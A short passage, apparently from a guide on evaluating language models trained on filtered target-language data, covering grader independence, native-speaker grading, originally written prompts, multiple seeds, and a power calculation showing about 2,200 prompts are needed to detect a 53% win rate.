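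The model that selects the data shouldn't also grade the results. Native speakers are the best graders. The test prompts should be originally written in the target language, since translated prompts could favour models trained on translations. Each version of the model needs several training runs with different random seeds, to show how much the results vary by chance.

The test has to be large enough too. Suppose the model trained on filtered data truly wins 53% of comparisons against the model trained on a random half. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 2,200 prompts:

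$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.5}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}200$$

With 40 prompts, the true win rate would have to be about 72%.
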